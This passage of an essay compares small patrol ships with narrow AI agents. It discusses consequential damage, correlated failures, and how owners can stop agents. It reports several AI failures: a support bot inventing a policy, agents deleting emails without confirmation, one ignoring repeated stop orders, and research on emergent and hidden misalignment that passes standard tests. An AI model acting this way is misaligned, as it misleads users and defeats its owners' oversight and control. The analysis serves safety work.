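HMS Trent, a River-class patrol vessel like HMS Tamar, provoked a reaction before it reached Guyana. Britain sent the ship to Barbados in early December 2023 to intercept drug smugglers, then on 24 December redirected it to Guyana for joint exercises. Venezuela claims the Essequibo region, about two-thirds of Guyana, and had just held a referendum on making Essequibo a Venezuelan state.

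On 28 December Maduro called the visit a threat and ordered a military exercise off Venezuela's eastern coast. He put the number of troops at 6,000, according to Rueda's *Venezuela will hold military exercises as a British warship heads to Guyana* (2023). An AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *Venezuela launches military exercise over British warship ‘threat’* (2023), gives the number as "more than 5,600". Broadcast footage showed fighter jets, ships and patrol vessels taking part, according to Caribbean Today's *Venezuela Deploys 5,000 Troops as British Warship Participates in Guyana's Military Exercises*.

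Rueda writes that HMS Trent can carry up to 30 sailors and 18 marines. Venezuela mobilised more than a hundred people for each person the ship could carry, even on the lower count of those mobilised.

Maduro objected to the visit because it implied that Britain would back Guyana. The ship's 30 mm guns were no serious danger to Venezuela. He said the visit broke an agreement he and Guyana's president had made earlier that month to settle their countries' dispute without violence. Guyana read the agreement differently, as its president had insisted during the talks on the right to work with partners on defence.

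Maduro may also have wanted a reason to hold an exercise, in which case the ship was mainly a pretext. An exercise is also much less serious than an attack. It costs money and raises the risk of a clash, but this one seems to have done no physical damage to Guyana or the British ship.

### Whom a platform represents and who reacts

A patrol vessel's guns, speed and crew limit its direct damage but not its consequential damage, because the people who react use their own means. Britain had frigates, Germany had ports that Icelandic trawlers used, and Venezuela had an air force. Halving the size of HMS Trent's guns would not change how many troops Venezuela could send out in response.

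The reaction depends partly on whom the ship represents. Guyana has four small patrol boats, and an exercise with only those boats would probably have attracted less attention. German fishery protection ships did similar work to the British frigates but sailed for an agriculture ministry. An owner can sometimes choose whom its ship represents, as Germany did, so it has some control over consequential damage.

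The size of the effect also depends on who is watching and what they have at stake. The *Naiguatá*'s crew fired shots near a foreign ship and then lost their own, but neither Portugal nor Venezuela had much to gain from a longer quarrel. HMS Trent's crew fired at nobody, but they arrived during a dispute over territory with vast oil deposits off its coast.

The side that reacts can also be harmed. Thompson (2022), in *The Second Anglo-Icelandic Cod War (1972–73)*, argues that using force in a dispute like this can jeopardise recognition of the claim behind it. Britain sent frigates that were much more powerful than Iceland's patrol ships, but this did not win it the fishing grounds.

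The third premise therefore holds for direct damage if the owner counts the platform's means correctly, but it fails for total damage wherever someone with larger means has a reason to respond.

### Agents whose output others trust

Some agents can do almost nothing except send messages, file reports or approve requests, but they exist to produce words that other people or programs act on. Their tool lists still look reassuring, and the scoring methods that security engineers use to compare permissions would tend to rate them as low-risk.

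In April 2025 users of Cursor, the coding tool whose agent would later delete PocketOS's database, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support. An AI support agent, signing itself "Sam", replied that this was expected because a new security policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other programmers believed it and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologised and explained that an AI had given the wrong answer.

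The support agent did this harm by answering an email. It deleted nothing and moved no money, so tighter permissions would have helped only if they had removed its ability to reply. The reply mattered because it appeared to come from the company, as the Air Canada chatbot's promise did, and because customers could leave. The loss may have been small, since some customers who announced on Reddit that they were cancelling may not have done so. The company responded by labeling AI-written support emails, which changes how readers treat a message but not what the agent can do.

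A narrowly scoped agent can have large effects through its reports. For example, an agent that can only read a company's server logs and file security reports cannot switch anything off, but if it wrongly reports a break-in, the staff may take the whole service offline as a precaution. Similarly, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police could have taken up detectives' time if the website had not marked it as spam.

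An agent that approves invoices does not send money itself, but payment software may send it as soon as the approval arrives, without further review. Because the agent can reliably trigger these payments, the owner should count every payment it could approve as part of its reach. The owner can then limit that reach, for example by having the payment software reject any invoice above £500 that only the agent has approved.

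An owner has fewer options when people decide how to respond to an agent's output. It can label the output as unchecked, send it to one trained colleague instead of the public, or stop the agent from speaking in the company's name. Each of these makes an expensive response less likely but also makes the output less useful, and there is no point in having an agent write a security report that nobody acts on, even if the report is harmless.

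### How often small failures provoke a reaction

A defender of the third premise can reply, probably correctly, that most small failures provoke no reaction. Heidbrink found reports of nearly 500 attempts by the Icelandic coast guard to stop German trawlers, and only one, the seizure of the *Arcturus*, led to the landing ban. Patrol ships also regularly visit foreign ports without any country deploying its air force in response. The Cod Wars, HMS Trent's visit and the Cursor case are well known because people reacted to them, so they provide very little evidence of how common such reactions are.

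But rare reactions can still account for most of the damage. If *d* is the average direct damage from a failure, *p* the chance that it provokes a reaction, and *c* the average cost of a reaction, then the expected damage per failure is

*d* + *p* × *c*.

Suppose a wrong message does £10 of direct damage, and one in a thousand leads to a reaction costing £100,000. The reactions then add an average of £100 per wrong message. If the owner tightens the agent's permissions until the direct damage falls to £1, the average total only falls from £110 to £101.

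An owner would also need many uneventful failures to show that *p* is small. If none of *n* independent failures has provoked a reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. It therefore takes about 300 such failures to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.

Failures may not be independent either. Britain sent frigates only after months of net-cutting, when the trawler captains had had enough. A support agent that gives the same wrong answer every day might likewise cause no trouble for weeks and then a great deal at once, and a count of reactions per message would miss this.

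Lists of AI incidents from the news can't be used to estimate how often agents' mistakes have large effects, because a failure usually makes the news when somebody has reacted to it. A better method would be for a company to draw a random sample of outputs from its agents' logs and have reviewers mark the wrong ones without knowing what happened next. The company could then follow each wrong output for, say, three months, recording who acted on it, what they did and what it cost. The results would be most useful if the company separated them by whether customers, colleagues or software acted on the output, and grouped together repeated mistakes of the same kind.

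Companies could also run experiments like the fake phishing emails many already send their staff. They could send realistic false reports, some apparently from a colleague and others labelled as the work of an AI agent, and count how many people act before checking. Comparing the responses would show how much the reaction depends on whom the sender seems to represent. The experiment would give a reasonable estimate of *p* for that workplace but not of *c*, because the company would stop it before anyone took an expensive step. Insurance claims might be a better source for *c*, though they would leave out uninsured damage.

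## Small models, narrow training and many copies

An estimate of the damage from one failure doesn't tell an owner how many failures to expect at once. The fourth premise of the argument for small platforms concerns the total over every ship or agent in service, and holds that this stays small if each one is small, cheap and single-purpose. In a patrol vessel these properties usually come together. With AI agents, "small and narrow" can mean four separate things:

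- A small model has relatively few parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- A cheap model costs little per completed task, which depends on its size but also on the hardware, the supplier's prices and how often it fails.
- A model trained for one purpose has had extra training on examples of one kind of work.
- A general model deployed for one purpose is the model that other customers use for everything else, with instructions and permissions added for a particular job.

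An owner can have a small model, narrow training or many copies without having the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is small by Anthropic's standards but is a general model.

### Small and cheap models as agents

Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, which makes chips for running AI models, argue for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

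"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that most agents use a large general model for a few repetitive jobs, with long prompts confining it to a fraction of its skills. According to the paper, a small model trained for those jobs would be good enough, and running one with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. The agent could still call a large model for the occasional hard problem.

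NVIDIA has an interest in this argument. The paper cites NVIDIA's own small models and its software for running them, although a footnote describes the views as the authors' own. The company also sells chips for large models, so it may profit whichever size customers choose. The authors concede that a big provider can keep its machines busier than a small owner can, which may offset some of the savings.

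The argument for small models, like Grove's case for the constabulary ship, is about cost and fitness for the job. It doesn't show that a small model does less harm when it misbehaves.

Newer tests support much of what the paper says about ability. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open models, which anyone can download, with GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. The 30 tasks ranged from following a simple instruction to planning over as many as ten steps. The best open model, with 26 billion parameters, passed 60.0% of its runs, and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. When run on its owner's computer, the open model cost about a fifteenth as much per success as GPT-5. But it failed every run of the long planning tasks, while GPT-5 passed 10% of them.

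A model with 26 billion parameters is too large for Belcak's definition, but one with 8 billion still passed 55%. Size matters more in some kinds of work. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested agents on tasks involving images and found that larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family completed significantly more of them.

An agent needs little skill to do some kinds of damage. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office with 18 tools for handling email, calendars and tasks. They labelled each tool by its effect, and counted deleting an event or sending an email as destructive because neither can be undone. The agent's instructions required the user's confirmation before any destructive action. In one set of tests, a model with 4 billion parameters deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times.

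Extra training raised that model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar tasks, and from 74% to 83% in a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking first only partly carried over to the shop, because the model had tied it to the names of the office tools. A well-trained small agent may therefore lose some of its trained caution when its owner gives it one new tool.

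Larger models can also make careless errors. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study in which leading models repeated an action in 56% to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Still, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models for most agent work but large ones for safety-critical judgement.

A small model probably limits harm that requires skill, such as hacking. It does much less to limit harm that requires only access. E-boats were also small, but their torpedoes made them dangerous.

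### Giving a model one purpose

The easiest way to give a model one purpose is to state it in the prompt. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested this by using each model to run 21 single-purpose agents and sending them requests outside their purpose. According to the paper's full title, the models almost always "enter the wrong chat", meaning that they answer these requests. A purpose stated in a prompt is evidently a weak limit on what an agent will do, though some lapses are harmless, such as an appointment-booking agent writing a poem.

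Fine-tuning changes the model itself by giving a finished model extra training. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording an agent's calls to its model, removing private data, grouping similar tasks and then fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. This can make the model much better at one job, but it doesn't necessarily remove the model's other skills, so a fine-tuned model is not like a ship built without a heavy gun. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves in areas the examples didn't cover.

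### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or suggested violence as a way to make quick money, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

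*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the results were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model usually behaved. Studies of this effect usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes gibberish.

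Betley's team did not see the effect in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. One explanation is that the model learns the apparent intent behind the examples and applies it elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) are sceptical that the model acquires an evil persona. They found that the effect weakened steadily as questions became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness. Rewriting the examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the effect by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same.

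Few owners would deliberately train an agent to write insecure code, but they might train one on a working agent's logs without noticing the bad habits in them. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that even models trained on benign web and programming tasks became more likely to carry out harmful requests, though they also got better at the tasks.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on artificial records of tool use. The model leaked information in 4.6% of tests before the training and in about 24% after it. Filtering the harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference, and records written to be benign from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%. An established public set of tool-use examples raised it only to 7.3%, so the choice of data matters. The authors expect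 the problem to appear only in specific settings.

### Whether small models are less susceptible

Emergent misalignment would be an argument for small models if it affected only large ones, and Schreiber and Goldstein found some evidence that it does. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The link with size was even stronger when models were trained on bad medical advice.

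*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models, including some with half a billion parameters. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 narrow sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. In the table, 0 means that training made behaviour no worse on average, and 1 is the worst possible score.

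| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

How much a model got worse was not clearly related to its size. The smallest model got worse by about as much as one three times its size, and the most resistant was in the middle of the size range. It may have resisted partly because its design let the training method alter less of it than of the other models. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each set of examples, so another run might change the order.

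The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so they can't rule out a jump above 200 billion. But their results show that small models can show the effect too, so an owner who fine-tunes one has to check it.

### Fixes that may hide the problem

Stopping training early seems to help avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misaligned models, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the new skill and no detectable misalignment.

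However, a model can pass standard tests and still be misaligned on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the models were told to write their answers inside a piece of Python code, which made the prompts look more like the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove this hidden misalignment.

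This is a problem for a model trained for one purpose, because its daily work resembles its training data. If a coding agent was trained on bad examples, its owner should expect the worst behaviour when it works on code, and may miss that behaviour by testing the agent with general questions.

Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of preventing the effect during training, and none worked perfectly. The most successful method mixed in safe examples to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability. Apparent cures also need careful checking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model with 14 billion parameters seemed to recover after about 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

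### A formula for the worst case

However an owner makes an agent small or narrow, the direct damage also depends on how many copies go wrong. A rough formula for the worst case is

D = *n* × min(*R*, *h* × *r* × *t*),

where

- *D* is the total direct damage
- *n* is the number of copies that fail together
- *R* is the reach of each copy, expressed as an amount of damage
- *h* is the harm done by each action
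- *r* is the number of actions per second
- *t* is the number of seconds until someone or something stops the copy.

The "min" takes the smaller of the two quantities. A copy does damage until somebody stops it or it has nothing left to damage.

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its employees' inboxes, and a faulty update makes the agent treat every email as junk. Each copy manages one inbox of 10,000 emails and deletes 20 a second, so in 180 seconds it deletes 3,600. The company could limit the loss by having the mail server cap each copy at 500 deletions, or by stopping each copy within 10 seconds.

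| Limit | Emails deleted by one copy | Emails deleted by 200 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 180 seconds, no cap | 3,600 | 720,000 |
| Stopped after 180 seconds, cap of 500 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Stopped after 10 seconds | 200 | 40,000 |

The cap works well for one copy, but if 200 copies share the fault, the company loses 100,000 emails while every copy stays within its limit. A copy reaches the cap in 25 seconds, so stopping it reduces the damage further only if it is stopped before then. That depends on who or what is monitoring it.

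The company could also set one cap for all the copies together. If the mail server accepted only 5,000 deletions an hour from the whole group, the faulty update would destroy at most 5,000 emails in those three minutes. But 200 healthy copies could then delete an average of only 25 emails each per hour. Making deletions reversible might be better, since *h* is close to zero for an email that the company can restore.

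The formula covers only direct damage, and it overestimates that damage when copies have access to the same things. If all 200 copies worked on one shared inbox, they could delete no more than its 10,000 emails in total.

The formula has no term for the model's size or price. A small model may lower *h* where causing harm takes skill, but the owner's permissions mostly determine *R*. A small model can also raise *r*, because small models tend to be faster. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, the best open model took 16 seconds per successful task, compared with 41 for GPT-5.

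Lower costs tend to raise *n*, because an owner who saves money on each task may well run more copies. At the reported costs, $100 pays for about 3,000 successful tasks with GPT-5 and about 45,000 with the open model on the owner's own computer. The effect of low cost is therefore the opposite of what the fourth premise states, unless something else limits the number of copies or their combined reach.

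### Fleets and copies

Even a cheap patrol vessel takes years to order and build, and it needs a trained crew before it can leave port. A fleet therefore grows slowly, which gives the navy time to find a fault in the first ship and correct it in the rest. But an owner can start 200 copies of an AI agent in minutes, at almost no cost beyond the computing they use.

Ships of the same class can share a design fault, but each has its own captain and crew. If HMS Tamar's captain misreads an order, HMS Trent's captain is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Copies of an agent run on the same model and usually have the same instructions. One bad update can affect all of them, and so can one instruction planted on a web page they all read.

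Suppose each of 200 copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the owner should expect about two a day and will almost never see ten. If all the failures come from one shared fault, the average is still two a day, but all 200 copies fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. A long period without failures is also weaker evidence of safety in this case, because 200 copies that share every fault provide only one independent test a day.

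Experiments on forecasting show how similar copies can be. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes groups of ten agents that used the same model to answer 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. For ten agents this gives about 1.4. Adding more barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.5. In the experiment, a group of ten was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

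Using models from different companies may help less than an owner hopes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such figures depend on the choice of questions and the definition of independence, since any two forecasters tend to fail on the hard questions.

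These experiments measured wrong predictions, which may not follow the same pattern as deleted emails. Agents from different companies are also unlikely to receive the same faulty update, which is probably reason enough to have a mixed fleet. But an owner can't assume that one model will catch another's mistakes.

Training separate specialists from one small model, as Belcak and colleagues recommend, may not make them independent either. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three misaligned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned separately, and found that some of the same internal components were involved in all three. Replacing the contributions of five components in each version with those of the original model reduced the bad behaviour. The study covered only one small model, but its result suggests that specialists can inherit a common weakness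 from their shared base model.

### Least autonomy

Agents can also add to each other's damage without sharing a fault. Least privilege can fail to prevent this if the owner applies it to one agent at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes that owners also count what an agent could bring about through other agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

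In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can create wire transfers and write to a queue of signing approvals. An engineering agent can read that queue and a release manifest, which lists what goes into a new version of the company's software. An approval in the queue can unlock the manifest.

Each agent looks harmless on its own, since the finance agent has no access to the manifest and the engineering agent can't approve anything. But someone who tricks the finance agent into writing an approval may get the manifest opened without anyone in engineering agreeing to it.

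Parisel measures how far an agent's influence stretches by arranging a company's resources in a tree, much like an organisation chart. The distance between two resources is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both and *F* is a sensitivity score between 1 and 2. (This *D* has nothing to do with the damage formula.) The finance agent's own two permissions are both in the finance branch, at depth 2, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/32, or about 0.05. The wire transfers and the manifest share only the operations branch, at depth 1, which gives 1.75/8, or about 0.22.

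Including the second agent therefore makes the finance agent's span four times as wide. Both agents remain below the example's limit of 0.5 for a single agent, so each would pass a separate check. The theory flags the pair because one agent can both influence the other and approve its access.

The company is invented, and Parisel has no field data on how often such combinations occur or how much harm they do. The method is deliberately cautious in treating any agent that can influence another as if it might gain the use of all the other's permissions, which could produce many false alarms. Its distance measure also ignores the type of action, so reading a file and deleting it count the same.

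Even so, the example shows a drawback of dividing work among many narrow agents. Each agent can affect less on its own, but the owner has more connections between agents to check. Counting each direction of influence separately, ten agents have 90 possible links, and 200 have 39,800.

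## Who can step in: crews aboard ships and people outside AI agents

An owner with many agents will sometimes miss a dangerous combination and have to stop something already going wrong. The fifth premise of the argument for small platforms is that someone can do this in time. A patrol vessel seems to meet this condition easily, because dozens of people live aboard within reach of the controls. An AI agent has no crew, so its owner has to act from outside, through software, and often on a computer in another company's building.

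### What a crew can do

The officer in charge of a ship's bridge steers from a console or leaves the steering to an autopilot. If either goes wrong, the crew can switch off the autopilot and steer by hand. On many ships they can also steer from a compartment near the stern. Engineers can stop the engines from the engine room, and sailors on the bow can drop the anchors.

The crew can also withhold force, because either the sailor who loads a patrol vessel's gun or the one who fires it can refuse. Military law in many countries requires sailors to refuse a clearly illegal order. But a sailor who refuses a lawful order faces punishment, so refusing takes courage and a quick legal judgement. In 1929 the *Dexter*'s crew kept firing until the *I'm Alone* sank.

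On a patrol vessel, the people who could stop a bad decision belong to the same crew that makes it. This helps when the captain misreads a chart and the navigator notices. It helps much less when the crew share the mistake, defer to the captain or want the same wrong thing. The Guinean officers who boarded the *Saiga* fired indiscriminately even though they had colleagues beside them.

An AI agent usually lacks even this imperfect check, because nobody reads along as it works. An owner can add a second model as a monitor, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that attackers can subvert such monitors too.

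An AI agent's owner is more like a naval headquarters ashore, which can order a captain to stop but can't steer the ship. Headquarters still has an advantage over the owner, because its order reaches a whole crew, some of whom may act on it even if the captain won't, while the owner's message reaches only the misbehaving model.

### The autopilot on HMNZS Manawanui

HMNZS Manawanui, a survey and diving ship rather than a patrol vessel, had a crew of 45, the same size as HMS Tamar's. On 5 October 2024 the crew was mapping uncharted water near a reef off southern Upolu, Samoa, ahead of a Commonwealth summit. The ship steered with thrusters, propellers that swivel to push it in any direction. While the autopilot was on, it controlled the thrusters and held the ship's heading even if the officer moved the manual controls.

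The New Zealand Defence Force's court of inquiry reconstructed the following minutes from the ship's voyage recorder.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot was on by now, holding a course towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer in charge tried to turn right, but the ship kept its heading |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reported "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer ordered the thrusters astern to stop the ship |
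| 18:17:03 | The officer called for an emergency shutdown |
| 18:17:20 | The captain reached the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hit the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | The officer reported having shut down the engines |
| About 18:22 | The crew dropped the anchors |
| 18:27:40 | The crew switched off the autopilot and regained full control |

The crew had more than three minutes between the first failed turn and the reef. They should first have taken the ship out of autopilot, which would have let them turn away, but they assumed that the thrusters had failed. When the officer ordered full power astern, the thrusters increased power but kept pushing forward, so the ship sped up instead of slowing down. It had been doing about 6 knots before the failed turn.

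Stopping the engines didn't require the right diagnosis, but they didn't shut down until 80 seconds after the officer first called for it, which was 24 seconds after the ship had struck. Even an immediate shutdown might not have saved the ship, because it would still have been moving towards a reef less than a minute away.

The court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering fault. It found that the supervisor on the bridge had not completed all the thruster training, and that neither the supervisor nor the captain held the qualification required for that ship, though the officer who was steering did. A navigation alarm began to sound more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, and the court noted no comment on it in the recording.

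Having people aboard did help after the ship ran aground. The crew searched for flooding, estimated the ship's stability and judged correctly when to leave. All 75 people on board got off, and the ship sank the next day, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025).

### Steering control on USS John S. McCain

In the Manawanui case a machine had control and nobody realised. On the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, one sailor had control of the steering and the crew believed that nobody did. Early on 21 August 2017 the ship was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Fourteen people were on watch on the bridge, including the captain. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* gives this sequence:

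1. At 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to handle both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor, at a neighbouring console, to take over the speed.
2. While moving the speed control across, the sailors accidentally moved the steering too. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, and he reported a loss of steering. The ship began to drift left.
3. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were no longer linked, so the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship left faster.
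4. About three minutes later, a sailor at the stern took over the steering. The controls there were already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left.
5. At about 5:24 the destroyer crossed the tanker's bow and the ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

Taking over at the stern is a physical intervention that an agent's owner can't make, and here it made the turn worse. The steering had worked throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The crew had a simpler remedy, according to the NTSB's findings, which PassageMaker reprinted. If they had pressed the emergency override button on the console when they thought they had lost steering, they would have regained control and probably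 avoided the collision.

The crew missed it for several reasons. The written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between consoles, and the sailors on watch were exhausted. They were running the steering in a backup mode that let a sailor at one console take control without agreement from the sailor at the other. Several of them had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

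The crew's checks on its own decisions also failed. Navy policy called for a larger, specially assigned team in such narrow waters, but the captain chose not to call out that team so that the crew could rest. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer all raised this with the captain, who did not change the decision.

These two accidents became famous because the crews failed. Sailors presumably switch off autopilots and correct each other's mistakes every day without an inquiry, so the two cases can't show how often crews step in successfully. They do show that people need more than access to the controls. People also need to know which system is in charge and have a way to take over that works even if they have misunderstood the fault.

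### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her email. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's software had to compact the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter summary to give the model room to continue. Her instruction was lost in the process.

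The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it continued. One of its commands included a note about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the small desktop computer it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb". She lost hundreds of emails, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*.

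It isn't clear why the messages failed. The model may have read them and carried on, or the software may have held them until the current job finished. A message is an instruction limit because it can stop an agent only if the software delivers it and the model follows it. Yue's original instruction had already failed in the same conversation.

Yue was at least lucky that the computer was close enough to run to. Much like an engineer shutting down a ship's engines, she could stop the agent without having to persuade it or understand what had gone wrong.

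### Four ways to stop an agent

Besides sending a message, an owner can end the process (the running program that carries out the model's requests), revoke the agent's credentials or cut its network connection.

| Method | Who can do it | How fast it works | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Anyone who can write to the agent | When the agent next reads it, if it obeys | Everything, if the agent ignores it |
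| End the process | Whoever controls the computer or the rented server | Seconds, once they have found the process | Requests already sent, and any other programs the agent started |
| Revoke credentials | The account's owner or the service's administrators | Often seconds, but some tokens work until they expire | Actions that need no credential, or that use another one |
| Cut the network | Whoever manages the computer's connection | Usually seconds | Changes to local files, and jobs already running on other servers |

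None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. Revoking an agent's access to a mailbox doesn't recall the emails it has sent, and the agent keeps whatever it has already read.

The best way to stop an agent depends partly on what went wrong. Ending the process is probably the best first step when an agent makes an honest mistake, because it stops every kind of action at once. If an attacker has steered the agent, the owner should also revoke its credentials, since the attacker may have copied them and could use them from another computer. An agent with its own aim might have started a second copy elsewhere, in which case ending the first would achieve little.

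If 200 copies of an agent share one credential, the owner can stop much of their work by revoking it. But sharing makes it harder to tell which copy caused the trouble, and revoking the credential cuts off the working copies as well as the faulty one.

Most companies can't do what Yue did, because their agents run on servers rented from a cloud provider. To end a process, an employee has to log in to the provider's website, find the right server and have permission to stop it. The provider's staff could in principle unplug the machine, but they would need to know which of many thousands it was, and might shut down other customers' programs too. The model also often runs on its developer's servers, while the program that carries out its requests runs somewhere else. Stopping either would normally halt the agent, but the owner is likely to control only the program.

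Stepping in takes time. Stopping an agent sooner reduces *t* in the damage formula, which helps when harm builds up over many small actions. Yue's messages covered three minutes, and a working stop button would have saved most of whatever the agent deleted in that time. But when a single request does all the harm, stopping the agent afterwards is too late. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In that time, a ship moving at 6 knots, as the Manawanui was before its crew tried to turn, travels about 28 metres.

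Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes a broader version of this argument. The law has long dealt with people who act on behalf of others, usually in part by monitoring them and enforcing rules against them. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work for AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

### Asking first, waiting and undoing

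If people are too slow to interrupt an agent, they can check its actions beforehand. Many coding agents ask their users before running a command or changing a file. Yue tried to get the same safeguard by telling her agent to "confirm before acting", but the model lost her instruction. That would not have mattered if the surrounding software had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button.

Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving pays little attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They suggest that users are likely to approve broad increases in an agent's authority to get on with their work.

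A 93% approval rate does not by itself show that users check requests poorly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm, and its users approve 930. The 70 they refuse could include all 20 harmful ones, which would mean excellent checking, or none of them, which would mean no real checking. A vendor could test this by slipping in some harmful requests that the software would never carry out and counting how many of them users approve.

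Even so, people may well become careless, since someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. If Yue's agent had asked about every email separately, she would have faced hundreds of decisions. A single list of emails to delete would have been easier to check, although she could still have missed an important message in a long list.

Another option is to let the agent act but delay the effect, as Railway now does with deletions. Somebody still has to review the action before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that begins on a Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, when an office may be empty. Delays also don't work for urgent tasks, such as blocking a hacker's access.

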